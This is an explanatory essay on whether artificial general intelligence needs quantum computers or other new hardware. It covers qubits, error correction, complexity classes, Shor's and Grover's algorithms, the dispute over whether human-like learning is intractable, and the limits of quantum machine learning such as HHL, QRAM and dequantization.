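# Whether artificial intelligence needs quantum computers or other new hardware

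## What the question asks and which machines it compares

AI systems today run on classical computers, whose memory holds bits that are each either 0 or 1. Some people doubt that such machines can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. They expect AGI to require different hardware: quantum computers, which use the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales; neuromorphic chips, which copy features of the brain such as its electrical spikes; or living nerve cells grown in a dish. Others think ordinary chips are enough, and that only the amount and price of computation matter.

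Hallquist (2013), in *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, put the quantum version of the question to readers of LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI. He was writing an article on whether robots could take all human jobs, and had met many people who claimed that no computer program could reproduce human intelligence. A couple of times he had also heard that human-level AI might need quantum computing, but only from interested amateurs. He didn't believe it himself, but wanted to know whether any academic did.

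Many replies ridiculed the idea that AI needs quantum computers. One reader summarized it as a syllogism in which intelligence and quantum computing are magic and ordinary computers are not. Another compared it to insisting on room-temperature superconductors before anyone settles Mars. Others asked which quantum effects the brain uses, and which algorithm central to AI would gain so much from a quantum computer that AI would be impossible without one.

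The most useful exchange began when someone objected that a classical computer can do anything a quantum computer can, only more slowly. Hallquist answered that he knew this, but that somebody might think AI is like code-breaking, where people generally accept that only a quantum computer will break certain codes in a realistic time. Another commenter said the argument should then be about the amount of computation, not about classical against quantum. A third replied that nobody can state how much computation a task needs without first saying what kind of machine is doing it.

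### What "requires" can mean

People in the thread were often answering different claims, because "intelligence requires hardware X" has at least three readings.

Saying that artificial intelligence needs new hardware can mean that no other machine could do the job at all, however long it ran. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose makes a claim of this kind when he argues that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computer program can do. A single classical computer that did the job would refute such a claim, even if it took a million years and whatever it cost.

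Saying that AI needs new hardware can also mean that other machines could do the job in principle, but would take too much computation or money to be practical. Hallquist sketched the best case he could think of, without endorsing it. It assumes that the route to AI is brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain in software. The computation needed to model quantum chemistry grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so an emulation that had to include the brain's chemistry might be beyond any classical computer. Hallquist expected that acceptable approximations would get around this. Claims that existing hardware is impractical need not involve quantum physics. Another commenter guessed that hardware to emulate the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, might cost from hundreds of billions to over a trillion dollars at the time, though such estimates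 go out of date as prices change. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that chips are running up against physical limits.

The last reading concerns experience. Perhaps a machine on the wrong hardware could match a person at every task and still feel nothing. The philosopher David Pearce wrote in the thread that classical digital computers "are (and will remain) insentient zombies". Someone could accept this claim and still expect a silicon system to outperform every living scientist. One commenter suggested that quantum effects might be necessary for consciousness but unimportant for intelligence.

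All three differ from the milder view that quantum computers would help AI, since something can help AI without being necessary to it. The physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven of Google expect something closer to this milder view.

### How a chip runs a neural network

A transistor is a microscopic switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0. Engineers wire transistors into logic gates, and logic gates into circuits that add and multiply numbers stored as strings of bits. A large AI chip holds tens or hundreds of billions of transistors.

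A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers. To produce one output, it multiplies every input by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The multiplications and additions for all the outputs together are equivalent to multiplying a matrix of weights by the list of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, the matrix holds 100 million weights, and one pass takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions.

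Each of those operations is one FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The pass therefore takes about 200 million FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. The multiplications within a layer can be done at the same time, which is why AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images, which do thousands of calculations in parallel. A leading data-centre GPU performs on the order of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low numerical precision sufficient for AI.

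Training a network sets its weights. The computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Running the network means using the finished weights. As a rule of thumb, running a language model takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because working backwards through the network to find each weight's share of the error takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

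Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. One chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 190 years, and 10,000 such chips would need about a week if none of them ever idled. Once trained, the model would use 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a single token, which would take one chip a fifth of a millisecond at the same rate. Someone who says AGI would require too much computation for silicon could mean training the model or running it, and in this example training takes more than thirteen orders of magnitude more computation than producing one token.

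### What a qubit holds and what a measurement returns

The transistors in ordinary computers also depend on quantum mechanics, as several people in the LessWrong thread pointed out. A quantum computer differs in that it stores information in qubits. A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as two energy levels of an atom, labelled 0 and 1. Describing it takes two numbers called amplitudes, *a* for 0 and *b* for 1. They may be negative or complex, and they satisfy |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², and leaves the qubit in the state measured, so the original amplitudes are lost.

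A qubit differs from a coin hidden under a cup because its amplitudes can be negative and so can cancel, an effect called interference. A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a definite 0 into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for both 0 and 1. It turns a definite 1 into the same superposition, except that the amplitude for 1 is negative. Applying the gate once to a 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before measuring gives 0 every time, because the two routes to 1 contribute +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the two routes to 0 contribute +1/2 each, which add up to 1. A coin tossed twice, by contrast, is as random as a coin tossed once. Measuring the qubit between the two gates removes the cancellation and makes the outcome random again.

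Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their combined state can't be captured by describing each one separately. Two qubits might have amplitude 1/√2 for 00, 1/√2 for 11, and zero for 01 and 10. Each qubit then gives a random result when measured, but the two results always match. Two sealed envelopes containing matching slips would also agree every time, but when experimenters measure many entangled pairs in several different ways, they find stronger correlations than any envelopes could produce.

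Describing two qubits takes four amplitudes, one for each of 00, 01, 10 and 11. An essay published by the American broadcaster PBS states that, in general, describing *n* particles takes 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 100 qubits, that is about 10³⁰ numbers. This rule easily leads people to the popular account in which a quantum computer tries all the answers at once.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains what is wrong with that account in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (2021). Suppose a lock has a 20-bit code, which allows 1,048,576 possibilities, and a quantum computer holds all of them in equal superposition. Reading the output requires a measurement, which returns one code at random. The chance that it is the right one is less than one in a million, no better than guessing. The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can read more than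 *n* bits of stored information out of *n* qubits, however many amplitudes it takes to describe them.

A quantum algorithm therefore has to arrange interference so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel while those to the right answer reinforce. The designer must do this without knowing the answer beforehand, and the algorithm must take fewer steps than a classical computer would. In 1994, Peter Shor found a way to do this for splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Researchers have since done so for some other problems, but only by exploiting special mathematical structure in each, as Aaronson stresses in Quanta Magazine.

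### Why one reliable qubit takes many unreliable ones

A stray electric field or a warm object nearby can record information about a qubit, which has the same effect as the unwanted measurement between the two Hadamard gates. This loss of superposition is called decoherence. Together with imprecise control, it gives quantum hardware far higher error rates than classical chips. *Mind the gaps* (Eisert and Preskill, 2025) puts the error rate of a two-qubit gate, the basic operation on a pair of qubits, below 0.5% on the leading machines and close to 0.1% on some. At 0.1%, a run of 1,000 gates has a 37% chance of containing no error. For 10,000 gates, the chance is about one in 22,000. In a conference talk, *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (Quantum Frontiers, 2025), John Preskill said that machines then ran thousands of two-qubit gates, while a wide range of applications needs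 billions or trillions.

Engineers can protect a classical bit by storing copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, or look at it without disturbing it. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) explains that quantum error correction instead spreads one qubit's information over many qubits and entangles these with auxiliary qubits. Measuring the auxiliary qubits shows where an error has occurred without revealing the stored information, and a classical computer then works out the correction. The protected unit is called a logical qubit, and the error-prone devices it is built from are called physical qubits.

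The extra qubits bring errors of their own, so the scheme pays off only if the hardware is good enough to begin with. For the surface code, a leading scheme that lays the qubits out in a flat grid, Eisert and Preskill give an approximate formula for the logical error rate:

P ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of a physical gate, 0.01 is the threshold, and d, the code distance, measures redundancy: a code of distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors. With p above 0.01, adding qubits increases the logical error rate. With p at 0.001, every increase of d by two cuts the logical error rate tenfold. In their example, an algorithm runs on 1,000 logical qubits for 100 million time steps, which requires a logical error rate P of around 10⁻¹¹ and therefore d = 19. The code then uses 19², or 361, physical qubits to hold the data for each logical qubit. Auxiliary qubits and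 the machinery for logical gates bring the total to about 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, or a million for the whole computer.

That ratio is very sensitive to hardware quality, as two experiments at distance seven show. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that Google's logical qubit, built from 101 superconducting physical qubits, had an error rate of about 0.143% per correction cycle, and that the rate fell by a factor of 2.14 for each increase of two in distance. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes a different code run on Quantinuum's trapped ions. That logical qubit used 13, 37 and then 73 physical qubits, and the error rate fell about twelvefold per step, to roughly 5 in a million per cycle. The last figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs,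 so it could easily be off by a factor of nearly two. It also covers only storage, and a classical computer did the decoding afterwards, whereas a working machine would have to decode as it ran. Trapped ions are also far slower than superconducting circuits.

Troyer and colleagues put the low end of useful work at 100 or more logical qubits with error rates around 10⁻¹⁰. If the twelvefold improvement continued down to that error rate, which is very uncertain, the ion design would reach it at distance 17, with about 430 physical qubits per logical qubit. With Google's improvement factor of 2.14, the same target would require distance 51 and more than 5,000 physical qubits per logical qubit.

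Other codes need far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the company QuEra has reached about two, again for storage only. A count of logical qubits therefore means little without their error rate and the operations they can perform, and Troyer and colleagues complain that researchers apply the term to a wide range of demonstrations. Eisert and Preskill describe circuits with 48 logical qubits on a machine with 280 physical qubits. The experimenters got low error rates by discarding the runs in which they detected an error, which in a long computation would mean discarding nearly all of them.

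## What a quantum computer can compute that a classical one cannot

Even if engineers built a quantum computer with as many reliable qubits as they wanted, an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could compute everything it could. The quantum computer would be faster, but only on some problems.

### The limits all computers share

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple imaginary computer, the Turing machine. It has a finite table of rules and an endless tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves along the tape and which rules apply next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following step-by-step instructions. Nobody can prove this, because "step-by-step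 instructions" is an informal idea, but the other standard definitions of computation all cover the same calculations.

There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and runs forever if it would or stops if it wouldn't. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

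A classical computer can compute anything a quantum computer can by simulating it, so a quantum computer can't solve the halting problem either. The classical program stores all 2ⁿ amplitudes of the *n* qubits and updates them gate by gate. A Hadamard gate on one qubit mixes the amplitudes in pairs whose labels differ only in that qubit, so the program replaces each pair (*a*, *b*) with ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2). A two-qubit gate mixes them in fours. After the last gate, the program squares the size of each amplitude to get the probabilities and uses them to pick an outcome at random. Rounding causes errors, but keeping more digits can make them arbitrarily small.

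A classical program that simulates a quantum computer may need an impractical amount of memory. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop's memory. Fifty qubits take 18 petabytes, a million times as much and roughly the memory of the largest supercomputers. For 300 qubits, the program would need about 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes, or about 300 billion bytes for every atom in the observable universe.

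The program can use less memory by taking more time. It can calculate the amplitude of a single output by adding up the contributions of every route to it, one at a time, as in the example of the two Hadamard gates. But every Hadamard gate doubles the number of routes. A circuit with 100 of them has about 10³⁰ routes, and a machine that added 10¹⁸ per second would take 40,000 years. These time and memory requirements apply to methods that work for every circuit. Many circuits, such as those that create little entanglement, can be simulated with far less, so a large number of qubits doesn't by itself make a computation impractical for a classical computer.

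### Easy and hard problems

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. As a rough rule, theorists count a method as efficient if its steps grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*. They sort yes-or-no problems into classes on this basis.

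| Class | Problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A classical computer can solve them in a polynomial number of steps | Is there a route between two towns shorter than 100 km? |
| BPP | The same, but the computer may use random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time | Do two algebraic formulas always give the same value? |
| BQP | A quantum computer can solve them in a polynomial number of steps, with the same allowance for error | Does a number have a prime factor below a given limit? |
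| NP | A classical computer can check a proposed solution in a polynomial number of steps | Does a large sudoku grid have a solution? |

The allowance for error is harmless because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer quickly makes mistakes very rare. Randomness can help, for example, in checking whether two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, substituting random numbers for the variables will almost certainly reveal the difference, and nobody has found a method without randomness that is efficient for all formulas.

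Everything in P is also in BPP, because a program can ignore its random numbers. Everything in BPP is in BQP, because a quantum computer can run classical logic and can produce random bits by measuring superpositions. Everything in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check a solution quickly. A classical computer with unlimited time can solve every problem in BQP or NP using a polynomial amount of memory. For BQP, it can do this by adding up the routes one at a time.

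Theorists generally believe that P and BPP are the same, that BQP contains problems outside BPP, and that P is smaller than NP, but they have proved none of these. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, concede that proofs are missing. They describe the evidence that factoring is hard for classical computers as empirical, because people have looked for an efficient classical method for about fifty years without finding one.

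The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. Any problem in NP can be efficiently translated into any of these, so an efficient method for one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Large sudokus are NP-complete, and so are many scheduling and routing problems. According to an explainer in Quanta Magazine (2023), such a method would make it possible to find optimal global shipping routes, break advanced encryption and prove mathematical theorems automatically. Factoring is in NP, because multiplying the factors checks the answer, but few theorists think it is NP-complete. A quantum computer that factors efficiently therefore may not be able to solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

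### Where the speedups come from

Shor's algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, one chooses another number, such as 7, and divides its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, so the sequence has a period of four, and 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. 7⁴ − 1 also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50, and 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, while 50 shares the factor 5. Some choices give nothing useful, in which case one tries another number. A classical computer can do all of this easily except find the period, which may be hundreds of digits long when the number being factored is.

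The quantum computer puts a huge range of exponents into superposition and computes the remainder for each. It then measures only the remainder, which leaves a superposition of the exponents that give that remainder, spaced exactly one period apart. Measuring the exponents now would return one of them at random and reveal nothing about the spacing. So the algorithm first applies the quantum Fourier transform, in which every remaining exponent contributes to the amplitude of every possible output. These contributions reinforce one another at outputs that match the spacing and cancel at nearly all others. A classical computer can then calculate the period from the measured output, usually within a few runs.

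The number of quantum gates needed to factor a number grows roughly with the cube of its length in bits, reaching billions for a 2,048-bit number. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a number that size would take a classical supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours, though nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could do it. People usually call this speedup exponential, although the running time of the best known classical method grows a little more slowly than an exponential and faster than any polynomial.

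Lov Grover's search algorithm of 1996 gives a smaller speedup but applies much more widely, because it only requires a way to recognize the right answer. For the lock with a 20-bit code from the previous section, each of the 1,048,576 codes starts with amplitude 1/1,024. A round of the algorithm first flips the sign of the right code's amplitude, making it −1/1,024, while the average over all codes stays at almost exactly 1/1,024. It then reflects every amplitude about that average. The right code's amplitude was 2/1,024 below the average, so it ends up 2/1,024 above it, at 3/1,024, and the others barely change. The next round raises it to about 5/1,024. After 804 rounds it is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly returns the right code. Trying codes one by one takes about 524,000 attempts on average.

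The speedup is quadratic, meaning that the number of steps falls to about its square root. In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test candidates. The square root of an exponential is still exponential, so a search through 2³⁰⁰ possibilities would take on the order of 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁵. Because quantum gates are slow, even the quadratic speedup saves time only on very large problems. To solve NP-complete problems efficiently, a quantum algorithm would have to exploit some structure in them, as Shor's algorithm does with the period. Nobody has found a structure that would make this possible, and most researchers don't expect to.

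### Whether intelligence includes a task of this kind

To argue from these speedups that intelligence needs a quantum computer, one has to name a task that intelligence requires and that is easy for quantum computers but hard for classical ones. Because AGI means doing what people can do, people must also be reasonably good at the task.

Factoring large numbers is easy for quantum computers and apparently hard for classical ones. It is also very hard for people, but nobody considers mathematicians unintelligent because they can't factor a 2,048-bit number.

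The same goes for simulating quantum systems, where the case for an exponential advantage is at least as good. Chemists study these systems by running experiments or using classical approximations that are often good enough, not by solving the equations of quantum mechanics in their heads. An AI system could do the same, or send the calculation to a quantum computer as a chemist would. Spiropulu and Neven define quantum AI as AI with access to quantum computing, which leaves open whether the rest of the system runs on ordinary chips.

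Planning is a more natural candidate, since people do it constantly. It often amounts to optimization, which means finding the best of a huge number of combinations. This is often at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, so quantum computers probably can't do it efficiently either. People settle for a decent combination instead. Spiropulu and Neven point to many kinds of optimization in which a quantum computer reaches a solution of a given quality in quadratically fewer steps than a classical one, and to some in which it takes exponentially fewer. They think a quantum AI could plausibly beat a classical one at chess or Go. It might, but classical computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the world's best Go players in 2016, so human-level play evidently doesn't require a quantum computer.

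The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem more central to intelligence, the frame problem. When something happens, a person somehow works out which of the countless things they know are affected. Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that solving this problem exactly is intractable in general. But nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, and no known quantum method would solve it efficiently.

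People can't do the known tasks where quantum computers have an exponential advantage, and they handle other hard tasks well by settling for approximate answers. Somebody might still discover a task that people can do and that gives quantum computers this advantage. But it would be odd for people to perform it if their brains work classically, since a classical machine would then already be doing it. Spiropulu and Neven argue that nature almost certainly creates its systems efficiently, and that a quantum computer must be able to simulate the process efficiently because nature is fundamentally quantum. That is a reason to think a quantum computer would be enough to simulate a brain, but not that a classical one wouldn't be, unless nerve cells use superposition to think, which is a question for neuroscience.

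Complexity classes are also a poor guide to everyday problems, because they describe how the hardest cases behave as problems grow without limit. The problems people face are limited in size and have plenty of regularities. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, claims that AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the good things people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and "most" is generous. The contrast makes sense, though, because designers of codes try to remove every pattern an attacker could learn, whereas language and images are full of patterns.

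### Superintelligence and the uncomputable

A 2024 article in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science* argues mainly that superintelligence, an intellect far better than people at almost everything, would require hypercomputation, and that quantum computers can't do it. Hypercomputation means computing things that no Turing machine can compute. Enthusiasts have long expected superintelligence to come from growing computing power, and some expect quantum computers to keep that growth going.

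A quantum computer cannot compute any function that a classical computer cannot. Proposals for hypercomputers, which could compute such functions, rely on time travel, infinitely precise numbers, or infinitely many steps in a finite time. Physics appears to rule these out. The Bekenstein bound, for instance, limits how much information a finite region of space can hold. A qubit's amplitude can have infinitely many digits, but Holevo's theorem limits the information anyone can read from the qubit to one bit.

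But superintelligence doesn't require hypercomputation. The article uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which compares a superintelligence with human beings, and they can't solve the halting problem either, unless Penrose is right that human thought is uncomputable. One kind of superintelligence that Bostrom describes would do what a human mind does, only much faster. The article acknowledges that writers on superintelligence rarely mention hypercomputation. So its main argument doesn't undermine the ordinary hope that faster machines will make AI more capable.

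The article confuses slow computations with impossible ones. It states that before Shor's algorithm no machine could factor numbers in finite time, but trying one divisor after another eventually factors any number. It also concludes that "quantum supremacy" appears infeasible. Preskill introduced that term for quantum computers doing things that classical computers can't do in practice, and Neven's team at Google claims to have done this already.

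The article is stronger on whether quantum computers could speed up existing AI methods. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, several studies found quadratic speedups in how the system chooses its actions. But learning still depends on how many times the system interacts with its environment, and a faster processor doesn't give a robot more practice per hour. Bayesian inference updates the probabilities of many connected events as evidence comes in. Doing this exactly in a large network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, so a quantum computer probably couldn't do it efficiently. These limits are reasons to expect less from quantum computers, but they don't suggest that silicon will fall short.

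### Whether learning to behave like a person is intractable

Many doubts about current AI have little to do with processors. Guerzhoy sorted well-known arguments against language models by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, takes too many steps, or can't be learned from a feasible amount of data, among other possibilities. Surprisingly many were about learning. Most of the learning arguments are informal, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove theirs mathematically.

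They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviour. The examples contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and some program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. Her program A, which must fit within a given size limit, only has to do slightly better than chance:

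Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The first term on the right is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. With n = 1,000, for example, a margin of one in a million could be enough. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its probability of success is also not too small.

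Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no efficient method can achieve even this. Their proof relies on a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the problem pairs a string of bits with a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some short program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. She would conclude that a perfect short program exists if the result beat chance, and that none exists if it repeatedly failed to. She would then have an efficient method for an NP-hard problem, which nearly all theorists think is impossible.

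From this they conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that breaking the mind into separate abilities and learning them one at a time wouldn't help, because putting them back together would be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that D changes its meaning partway through. It stands for human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently draw examples from, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof therefore establishes that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already believed, but not that human behaviour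 is one of the unlearnable ones.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. The networks succeeded on ImageNet partly because their design suits the structure of images, a built-in preference that researchers call an inductive bias. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. For instance, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

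A defender of the proof could answer that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that scramble information beyond recovery, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and points out that learning might be much easier if the examples included the written steps. A machine couldn't learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that was left out of the data, but people can't predict those either, so this doesn't rule out human-level AI.

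Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that Dr. Ingenia's advantages make her problem easier than the one real engineers face. This would follow if the advantages were the only difference, but her method must also work for every distribution, not just ours. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, though he notes that refuting it does not show that human behaviour can be learned. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original article.

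He has also argued more broadly that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them were intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This counts against the claim that creating human-like minds is intractable by any means. It is less relevant to Dr. Ingenia's problem, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, and it had a whole planet and billions of years.

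Even if the proof did apply to human behaviour, it would give no reason to prefer quantum computers. An efficient quantum learning method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance just as a classical one would, so quantum computers could then solve every problem in NP efficiently. The same limit would apply to neuromorphic chips and living nerve cells unless they could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and nobody has shown that any physical system can.

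## The cost of training and running neural networks on a quantum computer

Classical computers already train neural networks, so quantum computers aren't necessary for it. But training is expensive, and it consists mostly of linear algebra, which quantum computers can sometimes do in exponentially fewer steps. If human-level AI turned out to need more computation than classical computers could affordably supply, quantum computers might conceivably supply the rest.

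Whether a quantum computer could train or run a neural network faster depends on the total time needed to load the data, run the computation, and read out the trained weights or the network's answer. The largest speedups apply only to the computation.

### Solving equations with HHL

Many quantum algorithms for machine learning build on HHL, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented in 2008. It deals with systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known coefficients, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. Fitting a line to data points produces equations of this kind.

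The equations 3x₁ + x₂ = 8 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 0 can be solved using their matrix of coefficients, A. Multiplying by A stretches any vector in the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and any vector in the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 2. Mathematicians call these directions eigenvectors and the factors eigenvalues. The right-hand side, (8, 0), equals 4 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1). Dividing each part by its eigenvalue gives the solution, 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), or (3, −1).

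HHL does the same division on amplitudes. It starts with qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to b. It applies operations built from A and uses interference, as Shor's algorithm does, to write the eigenvalue of each part into extra qubits. It then rotates one more qubit by an angle that depends on the eigenvalue. If a measurement of that qubit gives the right result, each part has in effect been divided by its eigenvalue, and the remaining amplitudes are proportional to x. A list of *n* numbers fits into the amplitudes of log₂ *n* qubits, so 30 qubits can hold a billion unknowns.

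In the example, the final amplitudes are 3/√10 and −1/√10. Measuring the qubit therefore returns "first unknown" nine times out of ten and "second unknown" one time out of ten. It doesn't return 3 or −1, and repeating this measurement would never reveal the minus sign.

Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* (2015) sets out four conditions a problem must meet for the HHL algorithm to keep its exponential speedup. They concern loading the input, the sparsity of the matrix, its conditioning, and reading out the solution.

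The computer must load b quickly, because taking *n* steps to do so would cancel the exponential speedup. The entries of b must also be fairly even in size. If HHL could handle a b with a single nonzero entry, it would break the limit on quantum search that Bennett and his colleagues proved in 1997.

The matrix A usually has to be sparse, with only a few nonzero numbers in each row, and the computer must be able to look up where they are. Most neural networks, however, have dense weight matrices. A must also be well-conditioned, meaning its largest eigenvalue isn't too many times its smallest. This ratio, κ, is 2 in the example, but it can be enormous when two columns of data are nearly identical. With *s* nonzero entries per row and an allowed error of ε, the running time grows roughly as log(*n*) × κ × *s* / ε.

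Finally, the user must settle for a little information about x, such as the positions of any very large entries. Learning one particular entry generally takes about *n* runs, since each measurement destroys the state. This is awkward for training, because people who train a network normally want all of its weights.

Aaronson knew of only one attempt to work out an application from start to finish, a calculation of how objects scatter electromagnetic waves. The researchers could compute A and b from a formula for the object's shape, so they had no data to load, and they wanted only a few properties of the solution. Even so, they couldn't rule out an equally fast classical method for the same restricted problem.

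### Loading the data

Photographs and text don't come from a short formula, so quantum algorithms that learn from them usually assume a quantum random access memory, or QRAM. An ordinary memory takes one address and returns the item stored there. In a single lookup, a QRAM could take a superposition of a trillion addresses and return a superposition that pairs each address with its item.

Nobody has built a QRAM at a useful scale. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading design, which arranges switches in a branching tree. Each bit of the address sends the signal left or right, so the signal passes through only about 40 switches to reach one of a trillion items. The errors in a lookup grow slowly with the size of the memory. But the tree needs about a trillion switches, and a lookup in superposition follows many routes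 through them at once.

Error correction would have to cover all of those switches, raising the lookup time back to around *N* steps for *N* items. Without error correction, an algorithm can make only a limited number of lookups before it fails. HHL might work without it at achievable error rates. Grover's search through a trillion items needs about a million lookups, so each switch would have to fail far less often than once in a million uses, while current gates fail once in 100 to 1,000. A survey by Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew suggests that these problems might restrict some algorithms to around 2⁴⁰ items, or about a trillion.

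Aaronson points out that a QRAM also has to be passive, meaning it can't have a separate processor for each stored number. If it did, those processors could divide up the work and solve the equations classically in about (log *n*)² steps, without a quantum computer.

The alternative is to load the items one by one. Gundlach and colleagues assume a clock rate of 2 MHz and a hundredfold slowdown from error correction, which implies about 50 microseconds per operation. The largest text datasets contain about 10¹³ tokens, so loading such a dataset at one token per operation would take about 16 years. The computer would have to load it again after each measurement.

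### Classical algorithms with the same advantages

Some quantum speedups came from comparing a quantum algorithm that had its data conveniently prepared with a classical algorithm that didn't. In 2013, for example, Lloyd, Masoud Mohseni and Patrick Rebentrost published a fast quantum method for deciding which of two groups a data point belongs to. Aaronson noticed that loading the data in the straightforward way requires numbers of fairly similar size, and that a classical computer can then estimate the answer from a small random sample. The classical method is at most quadratically slower.

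A stronger candidate for an exponential speedup appeared in 2016, when Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products. It works on a table of users and products that has many missing entries, and assumes the table has low rank, meaning roughly that a few underlying tastes explain everyone's preferences. The number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

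Aaronson recounts in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* that he asked Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum recommendation algorithm. Tang tried for a year, but in 2018 found a classical algorithm that did. The quantum algorithm needs the data stored in a tree that makes them easy to load as amplitudes. A classical program can walk down the same tree, choosing branches at random, to pick large entries more often than small ones. Tang showed that a tiny sample chosen this way is enough to make good recommendations. Researchers call this kind of result dequantization and soon extended it to other problems involving low-rank matrices.

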